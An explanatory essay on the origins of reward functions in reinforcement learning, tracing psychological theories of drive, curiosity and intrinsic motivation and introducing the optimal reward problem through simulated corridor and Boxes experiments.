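# Where reward functions come from: intrinsic motivation and the optimal reward problem

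## The reward signal in reinforcement learning, and the claim that intelligence is reward maximization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn how to act from the consequences of its actions. The agent may be a program, a robot, or an animal that researchers describe in the same terms. After each step, it receives a single number, the reward signal, but nobody shows it the right action. It learns to make the total of these numbers as large as possible.

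Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. An engineer who wants a program to win at backgammon, for example, writes a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In animals, evolution produced whatever turns a meal or a fall into something the animal can learn from, so the question of where rewards come from belongs to psychology and biology as much as to computer science. The question has become more important since some researchers proposed that intelligence itself can be understood as a means of maximizing reward. The meaning of that proposal depends a good deal on what the reward is and who or what set it.

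### An agent, an environment and one number

A simulated mouse stands in a corridor of squares, with a crumb one step to its left and a piece of cheese three steps to its right. Eating the crumb gives a reward of 1, eating the cheese gives 5, and either one ends the run. Every other step gives 0. The mouse is the agent and the corridor is its environment. The state is the agent's current situation, which here is the square the mouse is on. The mouse's policy is the rule it uses to choose a direction in each state, which could be always left, always right, or some mixture of the two.

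The return is the reward that the agent accumulates over time, usually with later reward counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1. Going left to the crumb gives a return of 1, and going right to the cheese gives 0 + 0 + 5γ². If γ is 0.9, the cheese gives a return of 4.05 and is the better choice. If γ is 0.4, it gives only 0.8, so the crumb is better. A mouse that learns to maximize its return will therefore go right in the first case and left in the second, even though the corridor is the same.

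A value function gives the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each state. If the mouse always goes right and γ is 0.9, the correct values are 4.05 for the starting square, 4.5 for the next one and 5 for the square beside the cheese. The mouse has to learn these values, and a common method is temporal-difference learning. Each step moves the estimate for the square the mouse has just left towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the square it has just reached. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero and each correction closes half the gap. On the first run to the cheese, only the estimate for the last square changes, from 0 to 2.5. On the second run, the middle square's estimate rises to 1.125, because the estimate for the square after it is now above zero. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per run, so the starting square's estimate first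 rises on the third run.

*Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, compares reward and value to two kinds of reward in animal learning. The reward in a reinforcement learning system corresponds to primary reward, which evolution has built into the animal. The value function corresponds to secondary reward. A square that reliably leads to cheese becomes attractive in its own right, as a stimulus does once it predicts food.

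The example also shows how learning can go wrong. Once the mouse has eaten the crumb, if it always takes the step with the highest estimate, it will go left forever, because its estimate for going right is still zero. Designers usually address this by making the agent act at random some of the time. In a long corridor, however, random steps would hardly ever reach the cheese, which is one reason some designers add a reward for exploration itself.

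### Two claims about reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a "received scalar signal", a single number that reaches the agent at each step. Wanting to win at chess, wanting to be warm and wanting to keep a promise would then differ only in the rule that sets the number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field, which the paper calls dogmas.

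The second claim, about intelligence, comes from "Reward is enough", a 2021 article by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. Its central hypothesis, as quoted in a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". "Reward is enough" defines this reward, received by an agent acting in its environment, as a scalar, or one number at a time. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), which introduces a conversation with Sutton about the article, states the claim more cautiously, saying that maximizing total reward may be enough to understand intelligence.

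Silver and his co-authors describe intelligence as "subserving" reward maximization, meaning that an agent in a rich enough environment collects more reward if it can perceive, remember and generalize, so pursuing reward brings these abilities with it. They apply this argument to knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalization, imitation and general intelligence. Looking around, for example, takes time and effort, so an agent that maximizes reward has to learn when it is worthwhile. They also argue that social intelligence needs no separate principle, because other agents are part of the environment and an agent that anticipates them collects more reward.

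One can accept either claim and reject the other. A reader might grant that every goal can be expressed as a reward but doubt that the pursuit of reward explains how language arose, or believe that reward maximization produces every ability on the list but think that no single number can capture some goals. The computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" connects the two claims. If all goals are reward maximization, then under this definition intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximize reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that, on these two premises, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

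Neither claim specifies which reward the agent maximizes. Silver and his co-authors suggest that a squirrel's reward might be its survival time, its reproductive success or the avoidance of pain, and that a kitchen robot's might be how healthily its user eats, the user's positive feedback or some measure of the user's endorphins. Vamplew and colleagues use these examples to argue that real agents face several competing objectives. The examples also bear on where reward comes from, because a squirrel that maximizes survival time and one that minimizes pain would behave differently in many situations, yet the hypothesis applies equally to both.

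The word "received" in Sutton's wording is also ambiguous. Bowling and colleagues separate two readings. Under subjective goals, the reward is part of the agent's observations or can be computed from them. Under objective goals, an outside observer, such as the agent's designer, supplies the reward in addition to those observations. The objective reading is natural for the backgammon program but much less so for a mouse, which has no outside observer giving it rewards.

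### Two diagrams of agent and environment

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back states and rewards. A critic inside the environment evaluates the agent's behavior and issues the reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) presents a second diagram alongside this one, which splits the environment into an external part, the world around the organism, and an internal part, which contains the critic. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues adjusted the labels of the second diagram in an article with the same main title.

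| | Usual diagram | Revised diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Agent; environment | Agent; internal environment; external environment |
| Place of the critic | In the environment | In the internal environment |
| Output of the agent | Actions | Decisions, which the internal environment turns into actions |
| Input to the agent | States and rewards from the environment | States and reward signals from the internal environment, which takes in sensations from outside |

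In the 2004 paper, the organism is the agent together with its internal environment. The agent is only the part that learns and decides, so it is smaller than the animal. The muscles belong to the internal environment, as does the critic, the machinery that produces reward. In reinforcement learning, the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent can change at will, which is why a robot's motors are conventionally treated as part of the environment. The critic must also lie outside the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task left.

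Singh and colleagues wrote in 2004 that "the critic is in an animal's head." They credit Sutton and Barto with the underlying point that processes in an animal's brain determine its reward signals. These processes monitor outside events as well as the animal's own condition, including its blood sugar, memories and knowledge. Rewards that seem to come from other people, such as a pat on the head or a word of praise, are stimuli that the internal environment converts into a certain level of reward.

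In the corridor example, the revised diagram puts the cheese in the external environment and the number 5 in the mouse. A hungry mouse might compute 5 from the cheese, and a mouse that has just eaten might compute 0.5 from the same piece.

The critic can also draw on what the agent has learned. In the 2004 paper, changes in light or sound count as notable events for a simulated agent. When one occurs, the critic gives a reward proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the agent's learned model had assigned to the event. If the model gave the light a 20 per cent chance of coming on, the reward is 0.8 times a constant. Once the agent has practised with the switch and the model gives 95 per cent, the reward is 0.05 times the same constant. The reward falls because something inside the organism has changed, while the light has stayed the same.

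### Rewards and reward signals

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish rewards from reward signals. Food is a reward, and the activity that reward neurons in the brain produce in response to it is a reward signal. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more", a description that Singh and colleagues (2010) quote. In *Reward*, Schultz (2015) contrasts the scientific notion with the everyday one, in which a reward is a bonus for exceptional performance, such as chocolate for good school marks. The first function he attributes to rewards is learning.

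The 2010 article points out that, on this usage, what reinforcement learning calls "reward" is really a reward signal. Rewarding objects and reward signals can each occur without the other. Animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which involves no rewarding object in the ordinary sense, and a sated animal may have no interest in food. Confusing the two senses makes "maximizes reward" sound more familiar than it is. An animal that maximized rewards in Schultz's sense would accumulate food and mates, whereas an agent that maximizes its reward signal accumulates an internal quantity that tracks food and mates only as well as the critic does.

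If x is the condition of the external environment and i is the condition of the internal one, the pair (x, i) is a single state of a single environment. Each decision of the agent leads to a new pair with some probability, and the reward depends on the pair. The return has the same formula as before, and the same learning methods apply. The corridor has more states, since each square now has a hungry and a full version. Barto and colleagues note that most learning algorithms assume nothing about the reward function except perhaps that its values are bounded, so any process can generate the signal.

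In practice, the agent needs information about whatever its reward depends on. If hunger alters the reward but the mouse has no information about its hunger, the cheese is worth 5 on one run and 0.5 on the next. The mouse cannot learn why, and its estimates settle somewhere in between. In a simulation by Barto and colleagues, an agent that looks for food in boxes therefore observes its hunger as well as its position and the condition of the boxes.

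### Why "inside" and "outside" do not divide motivation

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a specific rewarding outcome, as in working for wages, and intrinsic when someone acts because the activity is enjoyable in itself, as in doing a crossword for fun. In the revised diagram, every reward signal comes from inside the organism, including the one for food. The two kinds of motivation therefore can't be distinguished by whether the reward comes from outside or inside the agent, as the usual diagram might suggest.

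Extrinsic and intrinsic reward both depend on outside events and inner ones, so this dependence cannot distinguish them either. The reward signal for food depends on an external object and on an internal state of satiety. Curiosity depends on external events and on how well the individual can predict them. Singh and colleagues recall the rhesus monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow studied around 1950, which worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any food reward. This is a textbook case of intrinsic motivation, yet the monkeys' interest plainly depended in part on the puzzles, which were external objects.

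The 2010 article treats the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly, while playing with a latch contributes by a long and uncertain route, and the rewards people call intrinsic are towards the indirect end. On this view, both kinds are primary rewards because evolution built them in. The distinction depends on a reward's history and usefulness, not on where the signal physically arises.

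Satinder Singh is an author of the 2004 paper, the 2010 article and "Reward is enough", so the revised diagram did not come from opponents of reward maximization. But the diagram makes the 2021 hypothesis harder to interpret. Suppose that the critic in the simulated mouse gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the mouse lies still and nothing for food. The mouse soon learns not to move, which earns it the maximum possible reward. It has needed almost none of the abilities that Silver and his co-authors listed, and if it were a live animal it would starve. Anyone who calls this mouse stupid is judging it by a measure other than reward, such as meals eaten or days survived.

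Real mice do not have such critics, presumably because ancestors that had them left few descendants. Some of the credit for an animal's intelligent behaviour therefore belongs to the process that shaped its critic. Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution selects for reproduction, while an organism pursues food, drink and company and need not represent reproduction as a goal in its brain. For a machine, the engineer takes evolution's place, and the engineer's purpose may also differ from the reward the machine learns to accumulate. If evolution or a designer makes the reward and places it inside the agent, what does maximizing that reward imply about the agent's intelligence?

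## From drive reduction to curiosity in psychology

In the 1930s and 1940s, one of the most influential psychological theories of innate reward was that it comes from relieving bodily needs. On this view, food rewards a hungry rat because it ends the hunger, and the rat wants other things only because it has learned to associate them with food, water, sex or escape from pain. Experiments then found behaviour in monkeys and rats that relieved no such need. Attempts to explain this behaviour led to the idea of intrinsic motivation, which computer scientists later borrowed.

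### Hull's drive theory

Robert Woodworth, who wrote about drives in 1918, borrowed the term from engineering, where it referred to the supply of energy that sets a machine in motion (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). Clark Hull, an American psychologist, then made drives the basis of a theory that he hoped would explain all behaviour.

In Hull's theory, a rat that has not eaten for a day has a bodily deficit, which creates a drive, hunger. The drive energizes the rat, which runs about and pushes at things until it happens to press a lever that releases a food pellet. Eating the pellet reduces the deficit, and with it the drive. This drive reduction is a primary reinforcer, an event that, without any earlier learning, makes the behaviour just before it more likely to recur. The next time the rat is hungry, it goes to the lever sooner. The theory explains thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain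 in the same way.

Now suppose the lever clicks whenever it releases a pellet. At first the click means nothing to the rat. After many pairings with food, the click becomes a secondary reinforcer, and the rat will learn new behaviors just to hear it. Hull used this process to explain every want with no obvious connection to bodily needs.

Drive-reduction theory was modeled on homeostasis, the processes that keep variables such as body temperature within the range needed for survival. In reinforcement learning terms, the drop in the drive is the reward signal. If a pellet lowers a rat's hunger from 8 to 5 on some scale, the reward is 3. The rat's learned estimate of what the click leads to is part of its value function.

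An animal that is fed, watered and free of pain has no drive, so the theory predicts that nothing will reward it except things it has learned to associate with past relief.

### Behaviour that reduced no drive

Some of the evidence against drive reduction came from how animals respond to food. Singh and colleagues note that animals eagerly eat food that meets no apparent bodily need, that its temperature and texture affect how much they eat, and that they prefer some tastes to others from early infancy. These findings suggested that animals seek what is pleasant, whether or not they need it. A follower of Hull could reply that pleasant tastes usually go with nourishment, but that doesn't explain why animals work for electrical brain stimulation, which supplies no nourishment and which they have had no chance to associate with food.

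Harry Harlow's monkeys posed a different problem because they worked at puzzles without any food reward, seemingly for the sake of the activity itself. Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the study, describes a two-week learning experiment in which eight rhesus monkeys had a mechanical puzzle in their cages. Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer published the result in 1950 and attributed the monkeys' behavior to a "manipulation drive".

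In 1954, Robert Butler and Harlow reported on monkeys that lived in dimly lit quarters with a door onto the next room. The monkeys quickly learned to solve puzzles or perform other tricks so they could look out. According to a textbook figure caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. This is hard to explain if looking is rewarding because it has led to food in the past, since the fruit should then have been the stronger incentive.

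Experiments with rats conflicted most directly with Hull's theory. Singh and colleagues report that under certain conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. A hungry rat that explores leaves a strong drive unreduced when it could eat immediately, and a rat that crosses the grid accepts pain, which Hull counted as a primary drive. Experimenters could also teach an animal something else by using the chance to explore as the reward, so exploration met Hull's test for a reinforcer.

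### Why exploration is not a secondary reinforcer

Hull's theory did offer an explanation. Rats find food by moving about, and babies get milk from people whose faces they look at, so exploring and looking might have become rewarding by association, as the click did.

One argument against this is that children explore spontaneously very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. A drive theorist could reply that newborns inherit this association through evolution. But then exploration would not be a secondary reinforcer, which is by definition something an animal has learned to value in its own lifetime.

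The other argument concerns extinction, the gradual loss of a reinforcer's power. If the lever keeps clicking but no longer releases food, the click stops being rewarding. Temporal-difference learning gives the same result. Suppose the rat's estimate for the click is 4 and each correction again closes half the gap. Once the food stops, the estimate falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and after ten clicks it is below 0.004. If exploration were a secondary reinforcer, it should also stop being rewarding unless it kept leading to food. Singh and colleagues report that it stays rewarding without further pairing.

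A drive theorist might answer that an animal's daily life keeps renewing the association, because even a laboratory rat has to move about its cage to eat. Singh and colleagues don't report how long exploration lasts without pairing, so it is hard to judge how strong this reply is. Early exploration is harder for a drive theorist to explain. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Singh and colleagues quote, concluded from both kinds of evidence that curiosity was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sexual appetite, pain or fear.

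Everyone in this dispute agreed that exploration helps animals survive. An animal that knows its surroundings finds food more easily and escapes danger more often. They disagreed about whether each animal learns to value exploration because of these benefits or is born valuing it, and the evidence favours the second view.

### A curiosity drive, or something other than a drive

Drive theorists can also add exploration to the list of primary drives. Harlow did this with his manipulation drive, and other psychologists in the 1950s wrote of an exploratory drive. The experiments don't rule this out. A monkey in a dim cage might build up a need to see things, as it builds up a need to eat, and satisfy that need by looking through a door.

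Adding a curiosity drive to Hull's theory removes much of the theory's content. Hull could point to a bodily deficit behind hunger, but nobody had identified one behind curiosity. If the only evidence for a curiosity drive is that animals explore, the drive just renames the behaviour, and a theorist could add a new drive for every activity that animals enjoy. The same worry applies to other motivational concepts, which Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, treat as a "black box" that psychologists should unpack.

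The rats crossed the grid to reach unfamiliar places, which is also hard to explain if curiosity is an uncomfortable state that exploration relieves. On that account, an animal should avoid whatever makes it curious, just as animals don't try to become hungry so that they can enjoy eating.

Berlyne looked for the missing condition in how a stimulus compares with the animal's memories and expectations. That comparison determines whether the stimulus is new, surprising, complex or incongruous. A picture of a fish with feathers, for example, is incongruous. On Berlyne's account, it sets off conflicting responses because it looks like both a fish and a bird, and the conflict raises the viewer's arousal. Looking longer supplies information that resolves the conflict and lowers arousal. This is still close to drive reduction, but it replaces the bodily deficit with a conflict that information can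 resolve. It explains why an animal examines a strange object, but it explains less well why an animal goes out to find one. Berlyne therefore treated a bored animal's search for stimulation as a separate kind of exploration.

Robert White moved further from Hull in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), which proposed a motive he called effectance. DiBello's *competence motivation* quotes him describing it as a "tendency to explore and influence one's environment". Satisfying this motive brings a sense of competence, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Unlike hunger and thirst, which regulate the body, effectance builds a person's abilities. Woodworth had anticipated this idea in 1918, when he wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause".

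According to *Effectance motivation* (2021), a chapter on the teaching site Wikiversity, White rejected anxiety reduction, deficit reduction and secondary reinforcement as explanations of exploration and play. In the anxiety reduction account, a strange place frightens an animal until it becomes familiar, so the animal explores it to reduce its fear. But fear alone doesn't explain why the rats crossed the grid to get in, since a frightened animal could stay away.

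Berlyne's and White's accounts can lead to different predictions about the same child. For example, a child might have one lamp that flickers at random and another that works with a switch. On Berlyne's account, the random lamp should hold the child's attention because it keeps being surprising. On White's account, the lamp with the switch should be more satisfying, at least until the child has mastered it, because it is the only one the child can control.

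Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory kept White's need for competence and added needs for autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (close ties with others). Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that these needs explain why some goals matter to people, which theories concerned only with how well people expect to reach their goals had not addressed. *Beyond Reinforcement*, a chapter on Deci's early work, presents the three as psychological equivalents of the physical needs in Hull's theory, because people function badly without them. This claim helps defend the theory against the charge of renaming, because researchers can look for harm in people who lack autonomy without first assuming that those people want it.

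### Whether external rewards undermine intrinsic motivation

If people need to act by their own choice, paying them for something they already enjoy might spoil it. Deci tested this in 1971 with students who solved puzzles in three stages. He paid one group during the second stage only and never paid the other. He then measured how long the students kept working on the puzzles during a free period, when they thought nobody was watching. According to *Classic research Edward Deci (1971)* (2020), students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzles in the third stage than those who had not. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, or overjustification.

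*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a literature review, describes two further early tests. One studied students who wrote headlines for a student newspaper. The other studied the half of a group of nursery school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. In both, participants who had received a reward did less of the activity after the reward ended than those who had not.

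Researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of the available experiments and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan answered with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covered 128 studies and found undermining for all the main kinds of reward that depend on doing a task. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

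Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in the same year with *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. They found that rewards in general do no harm, and that rewards for dull tasks increase the time people later choose to spend on them. On interesting tasks, they found that rewards did harm when they were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. The two sides therefore agreed more than their titles suggest. Much of the disagreement was about whether to include dull tasks in the average, and Deci's side fairly argued that a dull task leaves little intrinsic motivation to undermine.

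Lehtivuori's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, is the most detailed of these later syntheses. It combined 142 randomized laboratory experiments with 42 workplace samples. The table compares its results for free-choice behaviour with those of 1999. The numbers are differences between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A value of −0.40 means that about 66 in 100 unrewarded people would spend more time on the task than the average rewarded person, if the times follow a bell curve.

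| Reward given for | Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999 | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Completing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |

The two analyses agree, which is reassuring, though they presumably share many of the same experiments. Lehtivuori found no significant effect for unexpected rewards (−0.04) or for rewards that did not depend on the task (0.10), but found that positive feedback increased free-choice behaviour (0.33).

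The evidence that rewards reduce interest is weaker when researchers ask people how much they enjoyed the task. Lehtivuori found that only payment for working on the task reduced reported interest (−0.16), while payment for doing it well slightly raised it (0.11). In workplaces, rewards had no significant overall relationship with intrinsic motivation. Performance pay had a correlation of 0.05 with it, which was not significant and varied greatly between samples, while base salary and positive feedback each had a correlation of 0.19. The workplace studies were observational, so they can't show whether salary raises interest or interested people earn more.

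The effect is therefore well supported for people who expect a tangible reward for a task they already like, when the measure is what they do after the reward stops. It is much less safe to assume that the effect extends to jobs. According to the review of financial incentives, nearly all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. Jobs also keep paying every month. Saini, Uppal and Howard (2025), who study pay at work, still find meta-analyses on both sides. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a synthesis of 40 years of research, covers performance, which intrinsic motivation and incentives can both improve even if payment makes people less likely to continue for free. The effect also varies between groups. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 article on autism therapy, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with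 intellectual and developmental disabilities in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

### A problem for adding rewards together

The undermining effect is a problem for a simple reinforcement learning model of motivation. Suppose a student's internal critic gives a reward of 2 for a minute of puzzle-solving and 1 for a minute with a magazine. Payment adds 3 to the puzzle, so the student's estimate of its value rises from 2 to 5. When the payment stops, the estimate falls back to 2 but no lower, so the student should still prefer the puzzle to the magazine, as an unpaid student does. But after payment stopped, Deci's paid students spent less time on the puzzles than the unpaid ones.

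For the model to fit, the reward from the puzzle itself has to fall. Deci and Ryan argue that a paid student comes to see the money as the reason for doing the puzzle and no longer feels in charge. The critic would then give less reward for the same puzzle because of what the student remembers. Boredom is a rival explanation, since payment may lead students to do more puzzles and so use up the novelty sooner. Both explanations fit the finding that unexpected rewards do no harm, because a surprise reward at the end can neither control people nor make them practise more.

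Brain imaging suggests a change in how the brain values the activity, but this evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. In an experiment described in the 2026 article, researchers introduced performance pay for an engaging task and then withdrew it. People became less willing to continue, and activity also declined in the anterior striatum, a region involved in processing reward.

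Either explanation is compatible with reinforcement learning if the critic can take memory or boredom into account, but not if the reward function adds a fixed amount for interest to a fixed amount for money.

### What computer scientists kept and what they dropped

Robotics still uses Hull's drive-reduction idea almost unchanged. Designers have a machine monitor variables such as its fuel level and temperature, and reward it when a need decreases. Some of these systems also start a suitable behaviour when a variable crosses a threshold, which preserves Hull's claim that drives energize behaviour. A standard learning agent has no such trigger and responds to a need only in ways it has learned.

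Computer scientists also kept the division between primary and secondary reward. The evidence from newborns is one reason Barto and colleagues count rewards for curiosity and play as primary. An agent can then learn secondary rewards from these primary rewards, so a place where interesting things happen becomes attractive in its own right.

Berlyne's emphasis on the relation between a stimulus and what the animal knows has close parallels in work on artificial agents. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, and many researchers have since designed other curiosity rewards. White's concept of competence has a counterpart in work on agents that learn reusable skills before they are given a particular task.

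Reinforcement learning leaves out the role of feeling in motivation. Hedonic theories explain behaviour by pleasantness, but a learning algorithm works the same way whether or not anything feels pleasant. Barto and colleagues describe reward functions that have no obvious place for autonomy or relatedness, and they also leave out instinctive behaviour that needs no learning, even when it is intrinsically motivated. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning deals poorly with many aspects of motivation, but chose it because they wanted to study where reward functions come from.

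The most useful finding for explaining where reward functions come from was that animals don't learn to value exploration from its benefits in their own lifetimes, so evolution probably made it appealing. A programmer can simulate evolution's role by giving the same learning agent many different reward functions and comparing how well it survives under each.

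## The optimal reward problem and its first experiments

In 2006, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked why people want anything other than descendants, if evolution favors those who leave the most. Barto (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that this question partly inspired the work on reward functions that he and his colleagues began a few years later. In the first of these studies, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave the same simulated agent many different reward functions, scored each of its lives with a separate fitness function, and looked for the reward function that produced the highest score. Researchers now call this search the optimal reward problem.

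### The definition

The mouse is in the corridor again, with the crumb to its left and the cheese to its right. An observer gives it 1 point of fitness for each crumb and 5 for each piece of cheese, and it lives for 100 runs. The mouse always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random.

Suppose the mouse's critic copies the observer's scores and the first run happens to end at the crumb. As before, the mouse then goes left on every run and reaches a fitness of 100. Now suppose the critic instead gives −1 for the crumb and 5 for the cheese. After one crumb, the estimate for going left is negative, so every later run ends at the cheese. The fitness is then 1 + 99 × 5 = 496. The second critic's score for the crumb is wrong by the observer's scale, but it leads the mouse to a higher fitness on that scale.

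Singh and his co-authors put the problem in general terms. The agent A is everything except the reward function, including the learning algorithm and its settings. R is the set of reward functions that the agent's machinery can represent, and P is a probability distribution over environments in which the agent might find itself. When the agent uses a reward function r in an environment e, its life produces a history h, the full sequence of what it observed and did. The fitness function F turns that history into one number. The optimal reward function r∗ is the one with the highest average fitness:

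V(r) = 𝔼[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

r∗ = arg max V(r), over all r in R

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over random outcomes, and ∼ means "drawn at random from". The angle brackets stand for the interaction between an agent that uses r and its environment, which can turn out differently each time. "Arg max" gives the reward function for which V is largest, not the largest value itself.

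In the example, R contains two critics and P contains a single corridor. If some corridors had no cheese, a mouse with the second critic would get one crumb there and then nothing. Among mice that meet the crumb first, the second critic would do better on average only if more than one corridor in five had cheese. The best critic also depends on the agent, since a mouse that sometimes acted at random would eventually find the cheese under the first critic as well. An optimal reward function is therefore optimal for a particular agent, range of environments and fitness function.

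### Two searches, one inside the other

The definition contains two searches. Within a lifetime, the agent searches for good behaviour in the one environment it has, guided by the reward signal. Across lifetimes, evolution or a programmer searches for a good reward function, guided by fitness scores that the agent need not receive.

A computer can do this with two nested loops. For each reward function, the program repeatedly draws an environment at random, resets the agent's estimates, runs a whole lifetime and records the fitness. After many environments, it averages the results and moves on to the next reward function. Because the estimates are reset each time, only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next.

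Singh and colleagues therefore expected the reward function to capture what all the environments have in common, along with fixed features of the agent, and the value function to capture what is peculiar to one environment. Barto gives the example of food that tends to turn up in places with certain features. Evolution could make those features attractive from birth, but it would make a particular spot attractive only if that spot had provided food for many generations, and otherwise each animal has to learn the spot for itself.

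Later researchers adapted the definition to engineering. Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) replaced evolution with a designer and the distribution of environments with a single environment. Using a single environment loses no generality, because one that begins with a random draw can represent many. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot arm's reward might combine the gripper's distance from an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, while the designer cares only how reliably the trained arm picks things up.

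The version in *STRIDE* (2025), a paper on teaching humanoid robots to walk, differs more importantly because its fitness function scores the policy that training produces, whereas the original definition scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor performance early on. A reward function that leads to excellent behaviour only after very long training could therefore score well in *STRIDE* but poorly under the original definition.

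### What follows from the definition alone

The definition requires R to contain the fitness-based reward function, r_F. This function rewards fitness as it accrues, so the total reward over a life equals the fitness of that life. If fitness were the number of children, r_F would give 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times.

V(r∗) is at least as large as V(r_F), because the highest score in a set can't be lower than the score of any member. The optimal reward therefore never does worse than rewarding fitness directly, whatever the agent and the environments. Sorg states the condition for this guarantee, which is that the designer's own reward function must be among those searched. The guarantee follows from the definition of r∗, so it needs no experimental support and no experiment could refute it.

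The guarantee holds only on average, so an individual in an unusual environment may do worse with r∗ than with r_F. It also applies only to the true optimum, whereas a real search tests a limited number of candidates on a limited number of lives. Finally, r∗ may do no better than r_F. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning algorithm would arrive at the fitness-maximizing policy with a plain fitness-based reward.

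Whether R contains r_F is also less certain outside a simulation. In the experiments below, the agent can sense the event that counts as fitness, because eating makes it satiated. An animal can sense a birth, but not the number of its descendants ten generations later. In *STRIDE*, the designer's measure can likewise be queried only about a finished policy, so the robot can't learn from it directly. When r_F isn't available to the agent, one can still ask which of the available reward functions is best, but that function is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as r_F.

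Experiments have to supply the rest: whether the optimal reward is strictly better, by how much, and which activities it rewards.

### Boxes

The Boxes world is a 6 by 6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms with gaps between them. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, in one of six possible placements chosen at random for each lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail, and it can open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step because the food then escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, after which it is hungry again.

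The agent learns by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps an estimate Q for every pair of a state and an action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′. The last term is the highest estimate among the actions b available in s′, and α scales each correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and, with a small probability ε, a random one. The discount rate γ is 0.99. It applies only to the agent's estimates, so a late meal adds as much to fitness as an early one.

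The reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the condition of the two boxes, but not on the agent's position, which left seven possible situations. Singh and his co-authors searched through 54,000 ways of assigning these situations rewards between −1 and 1. For each reward function, they tried several settings of α and ε and kept the best result, so that a badly tuned learner would not make a good reward function look worse.

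They ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. The step condition is a crude model of childhood, when an animal can play but can't yet do anything that adds to its fitness. The table gives the winning reward functions from the 2010 article.

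| Situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
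| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

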